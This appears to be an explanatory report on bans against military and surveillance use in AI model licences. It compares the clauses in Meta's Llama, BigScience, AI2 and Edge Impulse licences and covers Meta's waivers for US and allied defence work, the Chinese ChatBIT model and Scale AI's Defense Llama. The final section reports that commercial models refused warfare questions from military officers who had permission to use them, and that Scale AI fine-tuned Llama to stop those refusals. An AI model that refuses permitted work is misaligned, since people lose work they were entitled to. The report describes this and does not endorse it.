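# Bans on military and surveillance use in AI model licences, and how they have been loosened

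## What is a use restriction in an AI model licence, and whom does it bind?

A use restriction, which some writers call a "behavioural-use clause", is a term in an AI model's licence that forbids certain uses of the model. Other terms deal with matters such as payment, credit or liability. Several well-known developers have written use restrictions to keep their models out of war, weapons work, espionage or surveillance.

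Meta gives away a family of language models called Llama. Anyone who obtains Llama 3 agrees to the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists things the user will not do with the model or allow others to do with it. In the part on activities that risk death or bodily harm, the first entry begins "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta kept those words in its policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences.

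### Open-weight and hosted models

Meta gives away the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, reportedly cost more than $10 million, according to a 2022 figure, and few organisations could have paid that to train their own. Using existing weights costs far less. Whoever holds them can run the model without its developer and can also train it further for a new purpose, which engineers call fine-tuning.

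An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever conditions the licence sets. A model with a ban on military use is not open source under the established definition of open-source software, which rules out discrimination against any field of endeavour, though newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". Developers who do not want to limit what their model is used for can choose a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

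A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partner controls. Users reach it through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) and never hold the weights. Its terms of service can contain the same bans as an open-weight model's licence, but the developer of a hosted model can cut a user off. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's Stanford survey from April 2024, examined 30 developers that had such rules, 12 of which released the weights of their main models openly. Klyman compared enforcement for a hosted model to content moderation on social media, and thought strict enforcement was close to impossible for a model on the user's own machine.

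### What a licence does that a principle does not

Many AI companies also publish principles, and a reader could fairly ask why a line in a licence should matter more than a line in a statement of values. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, gave the standard answer, in a proposal that they had first circulated in 2020. Ethical guidelines help to set norms, they wrote, but nobody outside the company can enforce them, and a company that breaks its own guidelines breaks no agreement. A licence is a contract. Intellectual property law gives the owner of a work control over who may copy and use it, so everyone else needs permission, and the owner can make that permission depend on how they behave. A user who ignores the conditions then faces two possible claims, one for breach of contract and one for infringement of the owner's rights. (How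 well this reasoning carries over to model weights is a disputed question.)

A model card, the information sheet that developers publish alongside a model, may list military work as "out of scope". Klyman points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract and that licences seldom refer to it. A warning that appears only in the card is therefore just advice to users.

Contractor and colleagues showed how to turn existing documents into licence terms. One example was a program that recognises objects in pictures. According to its published fact sheet, the program did badly in poor light, and the only bias its makers had tested for was gender bias. Because security cameras often produce dark, low-quality footage, the researchers used the sheet to derive a clause forbidding the licensee to use the technology for law enforcement, security or surveillance. This restriction was based on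 what the developer knew about the program's faults, but a licence can also ban military use because of an objection to the purpose itself.

Licences with use restrictions spread quickly. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are a family of licences that grant broad rights but restrict certain uses. The OpenRAIL versions add no other limits on use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In September 2022, 209 repositories (pages that each hold a model or a variant of one) used a RAIL. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24 per cent of all repositories with a licence, and another 3,566 used the Llama 2 licence, which has its own restrictions. Counting repositories somewhat overstates how widely RAILs were used, because they came fourth by downloads, behind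 Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licences, and many of the most popular models did not use them.

A "responsible" licence does not necessarily mention the armed forces. The model licence that the research collaboration BigScience (2022) published for general use has 13 restrictions, on matters such as defamation, medical advice and the prediction of crime, but no military clause. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that when developers assembled licences from a menu of clauses, the ones against disinformation were among those they chose most often.

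### How the parts fit together

The legal machinery has three parts, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains all of them in a few pages.

Meta's licence begins by giving the user a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model. The user accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept", or simply by using or distributing any part of the material. If the user breaks any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it.

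Meta's military ban is in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses separate from the licence. One sentence of the licence makes the policy binding. It requires users to follow the policy, gives the policy's web address, and declares it "incorporated by reference", which means it is treated as part of the licence. This arrangement is common but not universal. Klyman found that some developers keep one policy for all their models, others write the restrictions into a licence, and others put them in the general terms of service for everything they offer. When the list is on a separate page, the developer can edit it without changing the licence. Meta's policy for Llama 3 directs readers to its website for the "most recent copy".

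A flow-down clause requires each recipient of a model to pass the same use restrictions on to the next. It is meant to bind even recipients who have never dealt with the developer. For example, a small firm might download a model, fine-tune it to read satellite pictures and pass the result to a defence contractor. Meta's version of the clause is fairly light. The firm must give the contractor a copy of Meta's agreement along with the model, and the contractor accepts that agreement by using the model. Meta's policy also forbids the firm to "allow others" to use the model for a banned purpose.

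BigScience's licence has a more demanding version. The firm must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in its contract with the contractor, and must require its own users to comply with them. It may choose different terms on other matters, but it must keep at least these restrictions. The licence defines "distribution" to include offering the model as a hosted service, so a firm cannot avoid the clause by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the old one's output in order to imitate it.

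However, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of the BigScience text, Mitchell (2023) observed that the clause creates a duty to make the restrictions enforceable but no clear duty to enforce them. The clause also does not settle whether the small firm, the original developer, or both may act if the contractor ignores the terms.

### The developer stands outside its own rule

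All of these obligations bind the user, not the developer. Meta's policy lists things that "you" will not do, and the licence defines "you" as the licensee. BigScience's restrictions fall on "You", meaning whoever uses the model or exercises the permissions in the licence. The developer already owns the model and needs no permission to use it, so the conditions attached to that permission don't apply to it.

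The GNU General Public License, or GPL, obliges others who distribute modified versions of a program to share the source code, but it does not bind the program's developer. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* explains that the GPL is a licence from the developer to others, so nothing the developer does can violate it. The only penalty it mentions for a developer who does what the licence forbids to everyone else is the loss of "moral standing in the community". The owner may also release the same program under several licences at once, or under different ones at different times.

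An AI developer has the same freedom. If Meta forbids the public to use Llama for military purposes and then builds a military product with it, Meta has not broken its licence. Meta can also exempt a particular company from the ban. The Llama licence provides for individual permission in another case, requiring firms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion".

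The one real limit on this freedom is shared ownership. In the foundation's example, if a second programmer adds code to a GPL program, the original author needs that programmer's consent to release the combined version on other terms. A company that trains a model by itself needs no one else's consent.

Developers of open-weight models can loosen use restrictions more easily than they can tighten them. The Free Software Foundation holds that once the public has the right to use a program under the GPL, the author cannot withdraw it. BigScience made its copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and permissive licences contain no use restrictions for the developer to invoke later. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but copies already in circulation keep the terms they came with. The developer of a hosted model can generally tighten or loosen the rules for future use,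 because it provides the model as an ongoing service. Klyman reported that several of the policies he was studying changed significantly while he was writing.

The people whom a military or surveillance ban is presumably meant to protect, such as civilians in a war zone or people whose messages an intelligence agency reads, are in a weaker position than either party to the licence. They have not signed it and it gives them no legal claim, though they may have claims under ordinary law. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of the Llama licence and "may" terminate a violator's licence, but the licence does not oblige it to act on reports. If an injured person sued Meta over something a user did with Llama, the licence would require the user to cover Meta's costs.

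Mitchell asked whether he could sue for breach of the use restrictions if someone harassed him online with a BigScience model that another company had improved. He did not know. That would depend on whether a court considered him an intended beneficiary of a contract he was not party to, which the drafters could have settled in a sentence. Some other licences do settle it. The Hippocratic License, written for ordinary software, makes the user accept a duty of care towards people affected by the user's supply chain and gives victims of human rights abuses a right to sue. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*, which presents the licence, notes that ethical licences often allow the owner to terminate but seldom offer relief to people harmed by a violation. Even the Hippocratic License gives victims a right to sue only the user of the software, not its developer.

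The restrictions can still have an effect. Contractor and colleagues expected them to work mostly without lawsuits, because large organisations have lawyers who read licences before engineers may use the software, and who would rather avoid a model than risk litigation. That seems right for an established defence contractor, which has a legal department and could lose its reputation with customers. But the ban restrains a user that obeys the licence only as long as the developer withholds consent.

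A developer can loosen a restriction in three ways. It can grant a waiver, which permits named users to do what the published terms forbid but leaves those terms unchanged. It can rewrite the published policy so that it forbids less. Or it can relicense the model, which means issuing it or its successor under a different licence.

The ways of loosening a restriction differ in how much an outsider can see. A new licence is public, and a reader who has kept the old version of a policy can compare it with the new one. A waiver may leave no public trace. Klyman warned in 2024 that a company in a restricted industry could negotiate a private contract allowing what the public policy prohibited, while regulators and the public went on believing that the policy described how people used the model.

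## Which licences forbid military or surveillance use, and what do the words cover?

Some well-known AI licences have no military clause, and those that have one differ widely in what they forbid. Under one company's terms, an army hospital could not use the company's tools to keep patient records, but under another developer's licence, the same army could use the model for almost anything except weapons work and surveillance.

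### Licences without a military clause

Two of the best-known RAILs, BigScience's licence for BLOOM and its general-use licence, OpenRAIL-M, do not forbid use in weaponry or warfare. Introductions to RAILs often list these among the usual restrictions, and many readers assume that every RAIL forbids them. BigScience (2022) wrote the first licence for BLOOM, its multilingual language model, and adapted it into OpenRAIL-M three months later. BigScience described the new text as "almost the same", with small changes to suit other kinds of model, such as those that handle images as well as text.

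An army may therefore use BLOOM for most purposes, though a few general clauses limit it. One forbids any use that breaks applicable law, including international law, so it doesn't restrict lawful military operations. Another clause in BigScience's list bars users from generating or spreading personally identifiable information "that can be used to harm an individual". That wording covers a list of named people for an air force to bomb, though the drafters may have been thinking of stalkers and fraudsters. It doesn't cover a list of bridges, which contains no personal information.

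Many open-weight models have no use restrictions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, give Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi as examples. Of the nearly 650,000 licensed repositories they found on Hugging Face, about 12 per cent used a RAIL and about 62 per cent used an established open-source licence. The RAIL share had halved since January 2024, although the number of RAIL repositories had grown to roughly 78,000. These figures don't show how many models carry a ban on military use.

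### How common the clauses are

In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared the restrictions themselves. They took 77 clauses from seven responsible licences then in use. Two of the researchers coded the clauses independently, and the team sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only three had anything under the heading "Military":

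- Llama 2
- the ImpACT licences of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute
- the licence for GRID, a robotics platform

There was no military clause in BigScience's OpenRAIL, the AI Pubs RAIL for researchers, the CodeML OpenRAIL for models that write code, or the licence of Falcon, a language model from Abu Dhabi.

The Llama 2, AI2 and BigScience licences match the table on whether a military clause exists, but the table is a rough guide to how far each ban reaches. The researchers' weapons category covers "building or optimizing military weapons" and nuclear weapons work. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) has a broader clause that forbids use for "military weapons purposes", which would seem to include aiming a weapon as well as building one. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* is broader still, since it lists "military" without qualification and "nuclear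 industries", which would include a civilian power station.

The researchers also marked Llama 2 as banning military surveillance. Meta's policy doesn't use that phrase, and its nearest words are "military" and "espionage". They also classified a clause on live biometric identification in public places as "Military", although its wording concerns law enforcement. Without that clause, the group would still include three licences with a military clause.

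GRID's clause is the narrowest of the three because it covers only the "active deployment of weaponry". GRID is a robotics project, which may explain why it has such a clause. One roboticist told McDuff and colleagues that physical machines needed licence terms against the destruction of people or property, and that other licences lacked them.

The same group later put a licence generator online. A developer chooses what to license (a model, source code or a finished application) and then picks restrictions from a menu. Ten clauses are mandatory and 15 are optional. Between March 2024 and May 2025, developers used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests.

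McDuff and colleagues reported that developers chose clauses on warfare, injury and death less often than others. This needs a qualification, because a ban on use "for weaponry or warfare" was one of the ten mandatory clauses and so appears in all 308 licences. Developers could choose only whether to add more:

| Optional clause | Share of the 308 licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
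| Defaming or harassing others | 24% |
| Breaking the law | 23% |
| Building military weapons, or nuclear weapons work | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or bodily harm (two versions) | 14% and 13% |

The researchers' explanation is that developers found it hard to imagine how a text generator could lead to death or injury. They did not think developers considered death less serious than fake news, and they expected such clauses to become more common as AI moves into robots. That may be right, but there is another explanation for the military rows. A developer whose licence already bans warfare has little reason to tick another box about military weapons. The figures can't show how many developers would have banned warfare if the licence generator had left the choice to them.

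### A kind of user, a kind of activity or a kind of harm

Some clauses forbid a kind of user. The clearest AI example is Edge Impulse's *Responsible AI License*. Edge Impulse makes tools for running AI on small devices, and the licence covers its online service and its models. It bans anyone from using them for a military purpose, and bans military organisations from using them for any purpose. Its definition of "military" includes the US Department of Defense, the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the foreign counterparts of all these bodies. The definition excludes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The ban extends to any project that a military organisation sponsors or pays for, so a university laboratory could breach the licence by accepting a grant from an organisation that the definition covers.

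Ordinary software has similar licences. One that ScanCode LicenseDB lists as "woodruff 2002" forbids use in a "military or law enforcement context", which it defines to include contractors, subcontractors and research affiliates. Without such an extension, an air force could get round a ban on military users by hiring a private firm to do the work.

A ban on a kind of user is fairly easy to apply, since one can usually find out who the customer is and who is paying. But it covers an army's dentists as well as its gunners. Edge Impulse's licence lets the company waive the ban in individual cases, since the restrictions apply "unless expressly agreed in writing by an authorized representative".

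AI2's clauses forbid certain activities, whoever carries them out. Neither an army nor a private start-up may use AI2's work to design a missile, but an army may use it to run its payroll. AI2 graded its models and datasets as low, medium or high risk and wrote a licence for each level. Even the low-risk licence bans military weapons and military surveillance, and AI2 explained that all three licences shared certain basic rights and restrictions. The licences covered training data as well as models, so a team could breach them by training its own weapons system on an AI2 dataset. AI2 later moved some of its work to permissive licences.

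DeepSeek also banned an activity, but in looser words. Its October 2023 licence (DeepSeek, 2023) opens with sentences taken almost word for word from BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, but adds a military ban that BigScience's text lacks. Legaltech News (2025) summarised the ban as a restriction against "any military use". DeepSeek released its models up to V3 with use restrictions, then issued R1 under the MIT licence.

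"Military use" can mean use for a military purpose or use by the military. A soldier who asks a model to plan a missile strike is making military use of it in both senses. When an army cook asks for a soup recipe for 400 people, the user is in the military, but it is less clear whether the purpose is military. The developer could argue that feeding soldiers is a military purpose, and the army could argue that it is only cooking.

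Other clauses forbid a kind of harm, whoever causes it. Examples include BigScience's restriction on personal information and the generator's optional clauses on "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm". Such clauses cover a civilian gunmaker as well as an artillery unit, but not army payroll. They are also harder to apply, because somebody has to judge how directly the model must contribute to an injury. A model that schedules fuel deliveries for fighter jets, for example, contributes indirectly to any injuries the jets cause.

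### The ambiguity in Meta's clause

The military-use clause in Meta's policy is hard to interpret because it combines an activity with a harm. It has hardly changed since Llama 2. It covers military use and espionage, as well as materials and activities subject to ITAR, the US rules on exporting arms and technical information about arms. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) added two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons to the end of the clause.

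However, the clause is part of a ban on assisting in "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Meta placed it in a list under that ban, introduced with the words "including use of Llama 2 related to the following" (later versions name the newer model).

On a wide reading of Meta's ban, every military use counts as a dangerous activity, so all of them are forbidden, even running an army's payroll. On a narrow reading, the heading limits what the list covers, so military use is forbidden only when it contributes to an activity that could kill or injure someone.

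Meta's wording supports the wide reading. "Including" normally introduces things the writer considers part of the category, and "related to" describes a loose connection. The reference to ITAR also supports it, because those rules can apply to a technical drawing that puts nobody in immediate danger.

The rest of the list favours the narrow reading. It includes the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" and "regulated/controlled substances". If Meta meant to forbid everything related to those subjects, a bus company could not use Llama to answer passengers' questions, and a pharmacist could not use it to write a stock list that included morphine. Meta is unlikely to have intended either result. The same reasoning should allow an army to use Llama for harmless work.

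Neither reading is clearly wrong, and Meta's policy does not define "military". A cautious user would have to assume the broader one. Meta later granted exceptions for defence work, which suggests that it also read the ban broadly.

### Three prohibitions that people call "surveillance"

People use the word "surveillance" for several different activities, such as an army watching enemy troops, a police force scanning a crowd for a suspect's face, and a company working out from shopping records that a customer is pregnant. The licences treat these activities separately, and a ban on one rarely implies a ban on another.

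AI2 has the plainest ban on military surveillance. It covers "any research or development relating to military surveillance", so it applies to an engineer who designs a tracking system as well as to the officer who uses it. AI2 does not define "military surveillance". Photographing tanks from a satellite would presumably count. A civilian intelligence agency's work is a more doubtful case, because it is surveillance but may not be military. Meta's word "espionage" covers civilian spies more naturally, but it fits a soldier watching a hill through a drone's camera less well.

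AI2's licence has two clauses on police work. One forbids "real time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The other forbids the "predictive administration of justice" and similar uses in policing, immigration and asylum, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime. BigScience's clause covers the same fields but lacks the word "predictive". It forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, "such as predicting an individual will commit fraud/crime". If prediction is only one example of a banned use, the clause bans nearly all police use, including translating a witness statement. If the clause covers only uses similar to the example, the ban is much narrower. Meta's policies have no clause specifically about police surveillance.

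Some clauses restrict the use of a model to infer private facts about a person, whoever the user is. In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues found such a clause in only one of the seven licences, Llama 2's. Meta forbade users to "infer health, demographic, or other sensitive personal or private information" without the rights and consents that the law requires. In the Llama 4 licence, Meta reworded the clause and added information about a person's identity. The new clause exempts anyone who has obtained the right to do these things "in accordance with applicable law".

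That exception matters a great deal for governments, because a police force or intelligence service often has a statute or warrant that gives it the legal right to handle private information. In that case, Meta's clause does not stop it. The mandatory clause in McDuff and colleagues' generator is much stricter. It forbids using personal information to infer more about a person unless that person has given informed consent for a stated purpose and a limited time, which a detective could hardly ask of a suspect.

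Edge Impulse adds its own bans on building facial recognition databases from CCTV footage or images scraped off the internet, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions at work or in education. These bans apply whether the user is a soldier, a police officer or a private employer.

### Five uses under four licences

Suppose a government wants to use AI to summarise aircraft maintenance manuals for its air force, translate messages its army has intercepted, propose targets for air strikes, search street-camera footage for its police, and keep the records of an army hospital. The table shows how the wording of four licences applies to these five jobs, regardless of whether each product could do the work.

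| Use | BigScience (OpenRAIL-M) | AI2 (ImpACT) | Meta (Llama 4) | Edge Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft manuals | Permits | Depends on the aircraft | Probably forbids | Forbids |
| Intercepted messages | Permits in most cases | Forbids | Probably forbids | Forbids |
| Strike targets | May forbid if the targets are named people | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Street-camera footage | Unclear | Forbids live biometric identification and crime prediction | Permits if the police have the legal right | Forbids in most cases |
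| Army hospital records | Permits | Permits | Unclear | Forbids |

If an air force uses a model to summarise aircraft maintenance manuals, BigScience and AI2 both require it to label the summaries as machine-generated when passing them on. BigScience's licence otherwise allows the use. Whether AI2's does depends on whether maintaining the aircraft is a "military weapons purpose", which it probably is for a bomber but probably isn't for a plane that carries blankets. Meta's ban, read widely, forbids the work because it is military. Reading it narrowly may not help the air force much, since ITAR covers technical information needed to maintain many military aircraft and a mistake in a summary could cause a crash. Edge Impulse's ban applies because the user is an air force.

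The licences differ on whether an army may use a model to translate intercepted messages. BigScience has no clause on spying, but its clauses on unlawful use and harmful personal information could still apply, for instance if the army intercepted the messages illegally or wanted a translation that gave away an informant's address. AI2's ban on military surveillance covers the work when an army does it, but it is less clear whether it covers a civilian agency doing the same. Meta's policy prohibits espionage, and even read narrowly it may well cover a wartime translation, which could help someone plan an attack. Edge Impulse forbids the work for both an army and a civilian intelligence agency, because it counts both as military.

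**Strike targets.** Choosing what a weapon should hit is the easiest case for three of the licences. It is a weapons purpose under AI2's clause, and it clearly risks death under either reading of Meta's. BigScience's licence is the exception, since it might forbid using the model to list people as targets but permit using it to list buildings. Another of its clauses forbids harming people because of their social behaviour or predicted characteristics, which could apply if the model picked out unnamed people because they moved like fighters. GRID's narrower wording would probably also cover choosing targets, but it would not cover the other four jobs.

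AI2's clause on biometrics covers only live identification, so the police could search last week's street-camera footage for a red van, and apparently for a face as well. They could not use the model to predict who will commit a crime. AI2's ban on military surveillance does not affect a civilian police force. Whether BigScience's licence allows the search depends on how "such as" is read in its law-enforcement clause. Llama 4's terms would permit the search if the law gave the police the right to identify people in the footage.

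Edge Impulse's licence bans "activities associated with identifying criminal activity", which covers looking for a thief. It might not cover a search for a lost child. That search would then count as law enforcement, which Edge Impulse classes as "high-risk" and advises against but does not forbid. The licence also treats any high-risk use that is "arguably" prohibited as prohibited.

AI2's licence would let an army hospital use a model to keep patient records, since the job involves neither weapons nor surveillance. BigScience also permits record-keeping, but it forbids any hospital, military or civilian, to use the model for medical advice or to interpret medical results, so the hospital would have to stop the model from explaining a blood test. The wide reading of Meta's ban rules out the job because the hospital is military. On the narrow reading, the hospital could argue that keeping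 records endangers nobody, but it would also need the legal right to process patients' health information. Edge Impulse forbids the job outright. Its ban covers any project that a military organisation pays for, so moving the patients to a civilian hospital might not help if the army still funded the record-keeping.

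## How did Meta open Llama to defence work while its licence still forbade it?

Meta opened Llama to the US armed forces in November 2024 by granting an exception, leaving its published ban on military use unchanged. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers with ties to China's army had built a military chatbot on a Llama model without Meta's permission. The evidence on timing mostly suggests that the chatbot did not prompt Meta's decision.

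### ChatBIT

The Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), appeared on 1 November and described a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Two worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four were at universities in Beijing. The group had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights into "ChatBIT", a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects.

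*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is about using language models to sort the large amount of intelligence that armies gather from public material. The models could help, but they invent too many facts for analysts to rely on them. The researchers trained the Llama model on about 100,000 records of dialogue on military topics, collected from the internet. They compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that another team had made from a Llama model of the same size.

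ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna on each of four measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. These scores reflect how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, not whether the answer is true. A chatbot trained on 100,000 military dialogues should resemble a military reference answer more closely than a general-purpose one does, so these small gains are weak evidence that ChatBIT was useful to an intelligence officer.

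Cheung (2024), who studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, was more impressed. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* cited examples from the paper. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work accurately and Vicuna got it wrong. But the researchers picked those examples themselves. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper does not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

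Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. Cheung applies the 90 per cent figure to Vicuna, as an estimate of its general ability. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on military questions, which doesn't show that it is close to ChatGPT-4 on other tasks.

Meta played the episode down, partly with a poor argument. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at the company, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train most large models. But this compares fine-tuning with training from scratch. ChatBIT was built on a Llama model already trained on about a trillion tokens, so the Chinese team needed only to add to that training.

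It is unclear which Llama model the team used, and therefore which terms they broke. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 but said that Meta had released it in February 2023, which is when the first LLaMA came out. Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B", the name of a first-generation model. If they were right, the relevant text is Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which was much stricter than the policies that followed. It allowed only non-commercial research, forbade use for "military purposes" and for surveillance, and ended automatically if the user broke any term. It left no room to argue, as the later policies do, that harmless military work is allowed.

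Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta added in a statement that the alleged role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was already spending more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States.

ChatBIT was one of several Chinese projects that explored military or police uses of Llama. Cheung described a study from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence conglomerate, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made quick adjustments during the simulated fight. The combination raised the scores for jamming strategies by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at Norinco, a sanctioned Chinese defence group, were exploring Llama 2 for controlling simulated troops in training exercises, and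 other researchers were studying Llama for police work. The security company Recorded Future later judged, in *Artificial Eyes*, that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence tasks.

### The announcement and its extensions

On Monday 4 November, the day before the US presidential election, Meta's president of global affairs announced the exception in a blog post. Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to private companies supporting them. He named 14 partners:

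- Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, and three technology companies that sell to the military: Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI
- the consultancies and government contractors Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos
- the cloud, software and data companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake

Some of the work was far removed from combat. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyse data and improve business processes, and Deloitte was bringing it to agencies and non-profits concerned with education, energy and small businesses. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for sensitive government data.

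Scale AI's work was plainly military. Clegg wrote that the company was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". He also suggested general uses for language models, such as logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defences. He set no limits on weapons or surveillance, and left it to countries using AI for national security to do so ethically and in line with international law.

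Clegg's post did not mention the acceptable use policy, but news agency reports carried by Deccan Herald and NDTV described the move as an exception to it. According to NDTV, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also have access. The list covered the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement and did not include Israel.

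In September 2025, Meta widened the exception again to include France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with "NATO and European Union institutions" (Kaplan, 2025; Galvin, 2025). On 22 September, the General Services Administration, which helps the US government buy goods and services, announced an arrangement with Meta to make Llama more accessible to every federal department (GSA, 2025).

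The scope of "NATO" is not quite clear. It more likely means the alliance's own bodies than the armed forces of every member, since France, Germany and Italy, all members, are named separately. In that case, the Polish or Dutch defence ministry would still need permission.

Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding further countries "in consultation with the US government", although the licence leaves such exceptions to Meta alone.

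The list of partners had also changed. Kaplan named 19, including newcomers such as Google Cloud, the chipmaker AMD and C3 AI. Deloitte and Leidos were missing, but the list ended with "and others", so they may still have been involved.

### A waiver, with the ban still in print

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after Clegg's announcement, its new acceptable use policy kept the military ban, with no exception for the United States or its allies. The ban also remained in Meta's policy for Llama 2.

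This makes the arrangement a waiver. Read on its own, the Llama 4 policy seems to bar every army from using the model, but Meta allows the armies of at least ten countries to use it.

With a waiver, Meta could exempt governments as requests came up and keep the ban for everyone else. If it had deleted the word "military" from the policy, it would have lifted the ban for the PLA too, a few days after telling Reuters that the PLA's use was unauthorised. It could have listed the permitted governments in the policy instead, but then it would have had to publish a new version each time it added a country.

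Other users can ask for an exception too. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites anyone with a "use case that is currently prohibited" to email a detailed request, and promises to consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". It mentions government agencies and "government partners", as well as researchers and universities. The offer covers every restriction in the licence and the policy, not only those on defence. Meta has since released a newer family of models, Muse, but it still offers Llama with this route to an exception.

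The same page shows that Meta expects everyone else to follow the policy strictly. In one of its examples, an electric company wants to use Llama to help manage the power grid in the city of Burlington, and Meta answers that the policy forbids it. The company would have to write to Meta for permission, whereas Scale AI already had Meta's approval to help plan military operations.

Clegg's announcement appeared to admit a whole class of users, US agencies and the companies supporting their national security work, but the email route is for individual applicants. A small firm with a contract to translate documents for the US Navy, for example, would belong to that class without being one of the 14 partners. It might treat Clegg's blog post as permission to use Llama. A cautious lawyer would probably want written confirmation from Meta first, because Clegg doesn't mention the licence in the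 post or say that any restriction no longer applies.

### What Meta has not made public

Meta has not published the permissions, so outsiders do not know whether they are signed contracts, letters or something less formal, or whether the partners pay for them. Outsiders also do not know whether a permission for Llama 3 carries over to Llama 4, or whether Meta can withdraw one once an army depends on the model.

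The most important unknown is whether the exempted users face any limits on weapons or surveillance work. Clegg and Kaplan both gave examples of acceptable work, but neither named anything these users may not do. A private agreement could, for instance, forbid a partner to put Llama in an autonomous weapon or use it to monitor a country's own citizens. The little evidence available suggests few limits or none, because NDTV reported that Meta would have no say in how US agencies or its partners used the technology.

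There is also no public list of who asked and what Meta decided. Israel was not among the countries reported in 2024 or those Kaplan added in 2025. That could mean Meta refused a request, Israel never made one, or Meta agreed privately.

Meta's Llama 4 policy also withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the European Union. When Kaplan later opened Llama to France, Germany and Italy for defence work, he mentioned neither this restriction nor the one on military use. A German arms company that wanted Llama 4 to read satellite pictures would therefore need Meta to lift both.

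Even if the permissions do contain limits, Meta cannot easily tell whether users keep to them. Llama is an open-weight model, and Meta states that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded copy or what comes out. Kaplan presented this as an advantage for governments, which can train the model on their own secret data, run it on classified networks and load it onto devices in the field. When an agency uses Llama through Amazon or Microsoft, that company runs the model, so Meta still cannot cut off access itself.

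### Defense Llama

The best-documented military product built on Llama is Defense Llama, which Scale AI released on the day of Clegg's announcement. Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and sells software to the US military. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a version of Llama 3 for planning military or intelligence operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". The model runs only inside Donovan, Scale's platform for government users, in environments that the US government controls. Scale also offered it for integration into command and control systems, which commanders use to direct their forces.

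Scale built Defense Llama because commercial language models refuse many questions about warfare, which Meta's permission alone could not change. Developers train the models to refuse such questions, and they kept refusing when officers used them on secure military networks. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that an officer who asks for help with a military exercise and gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop shut.

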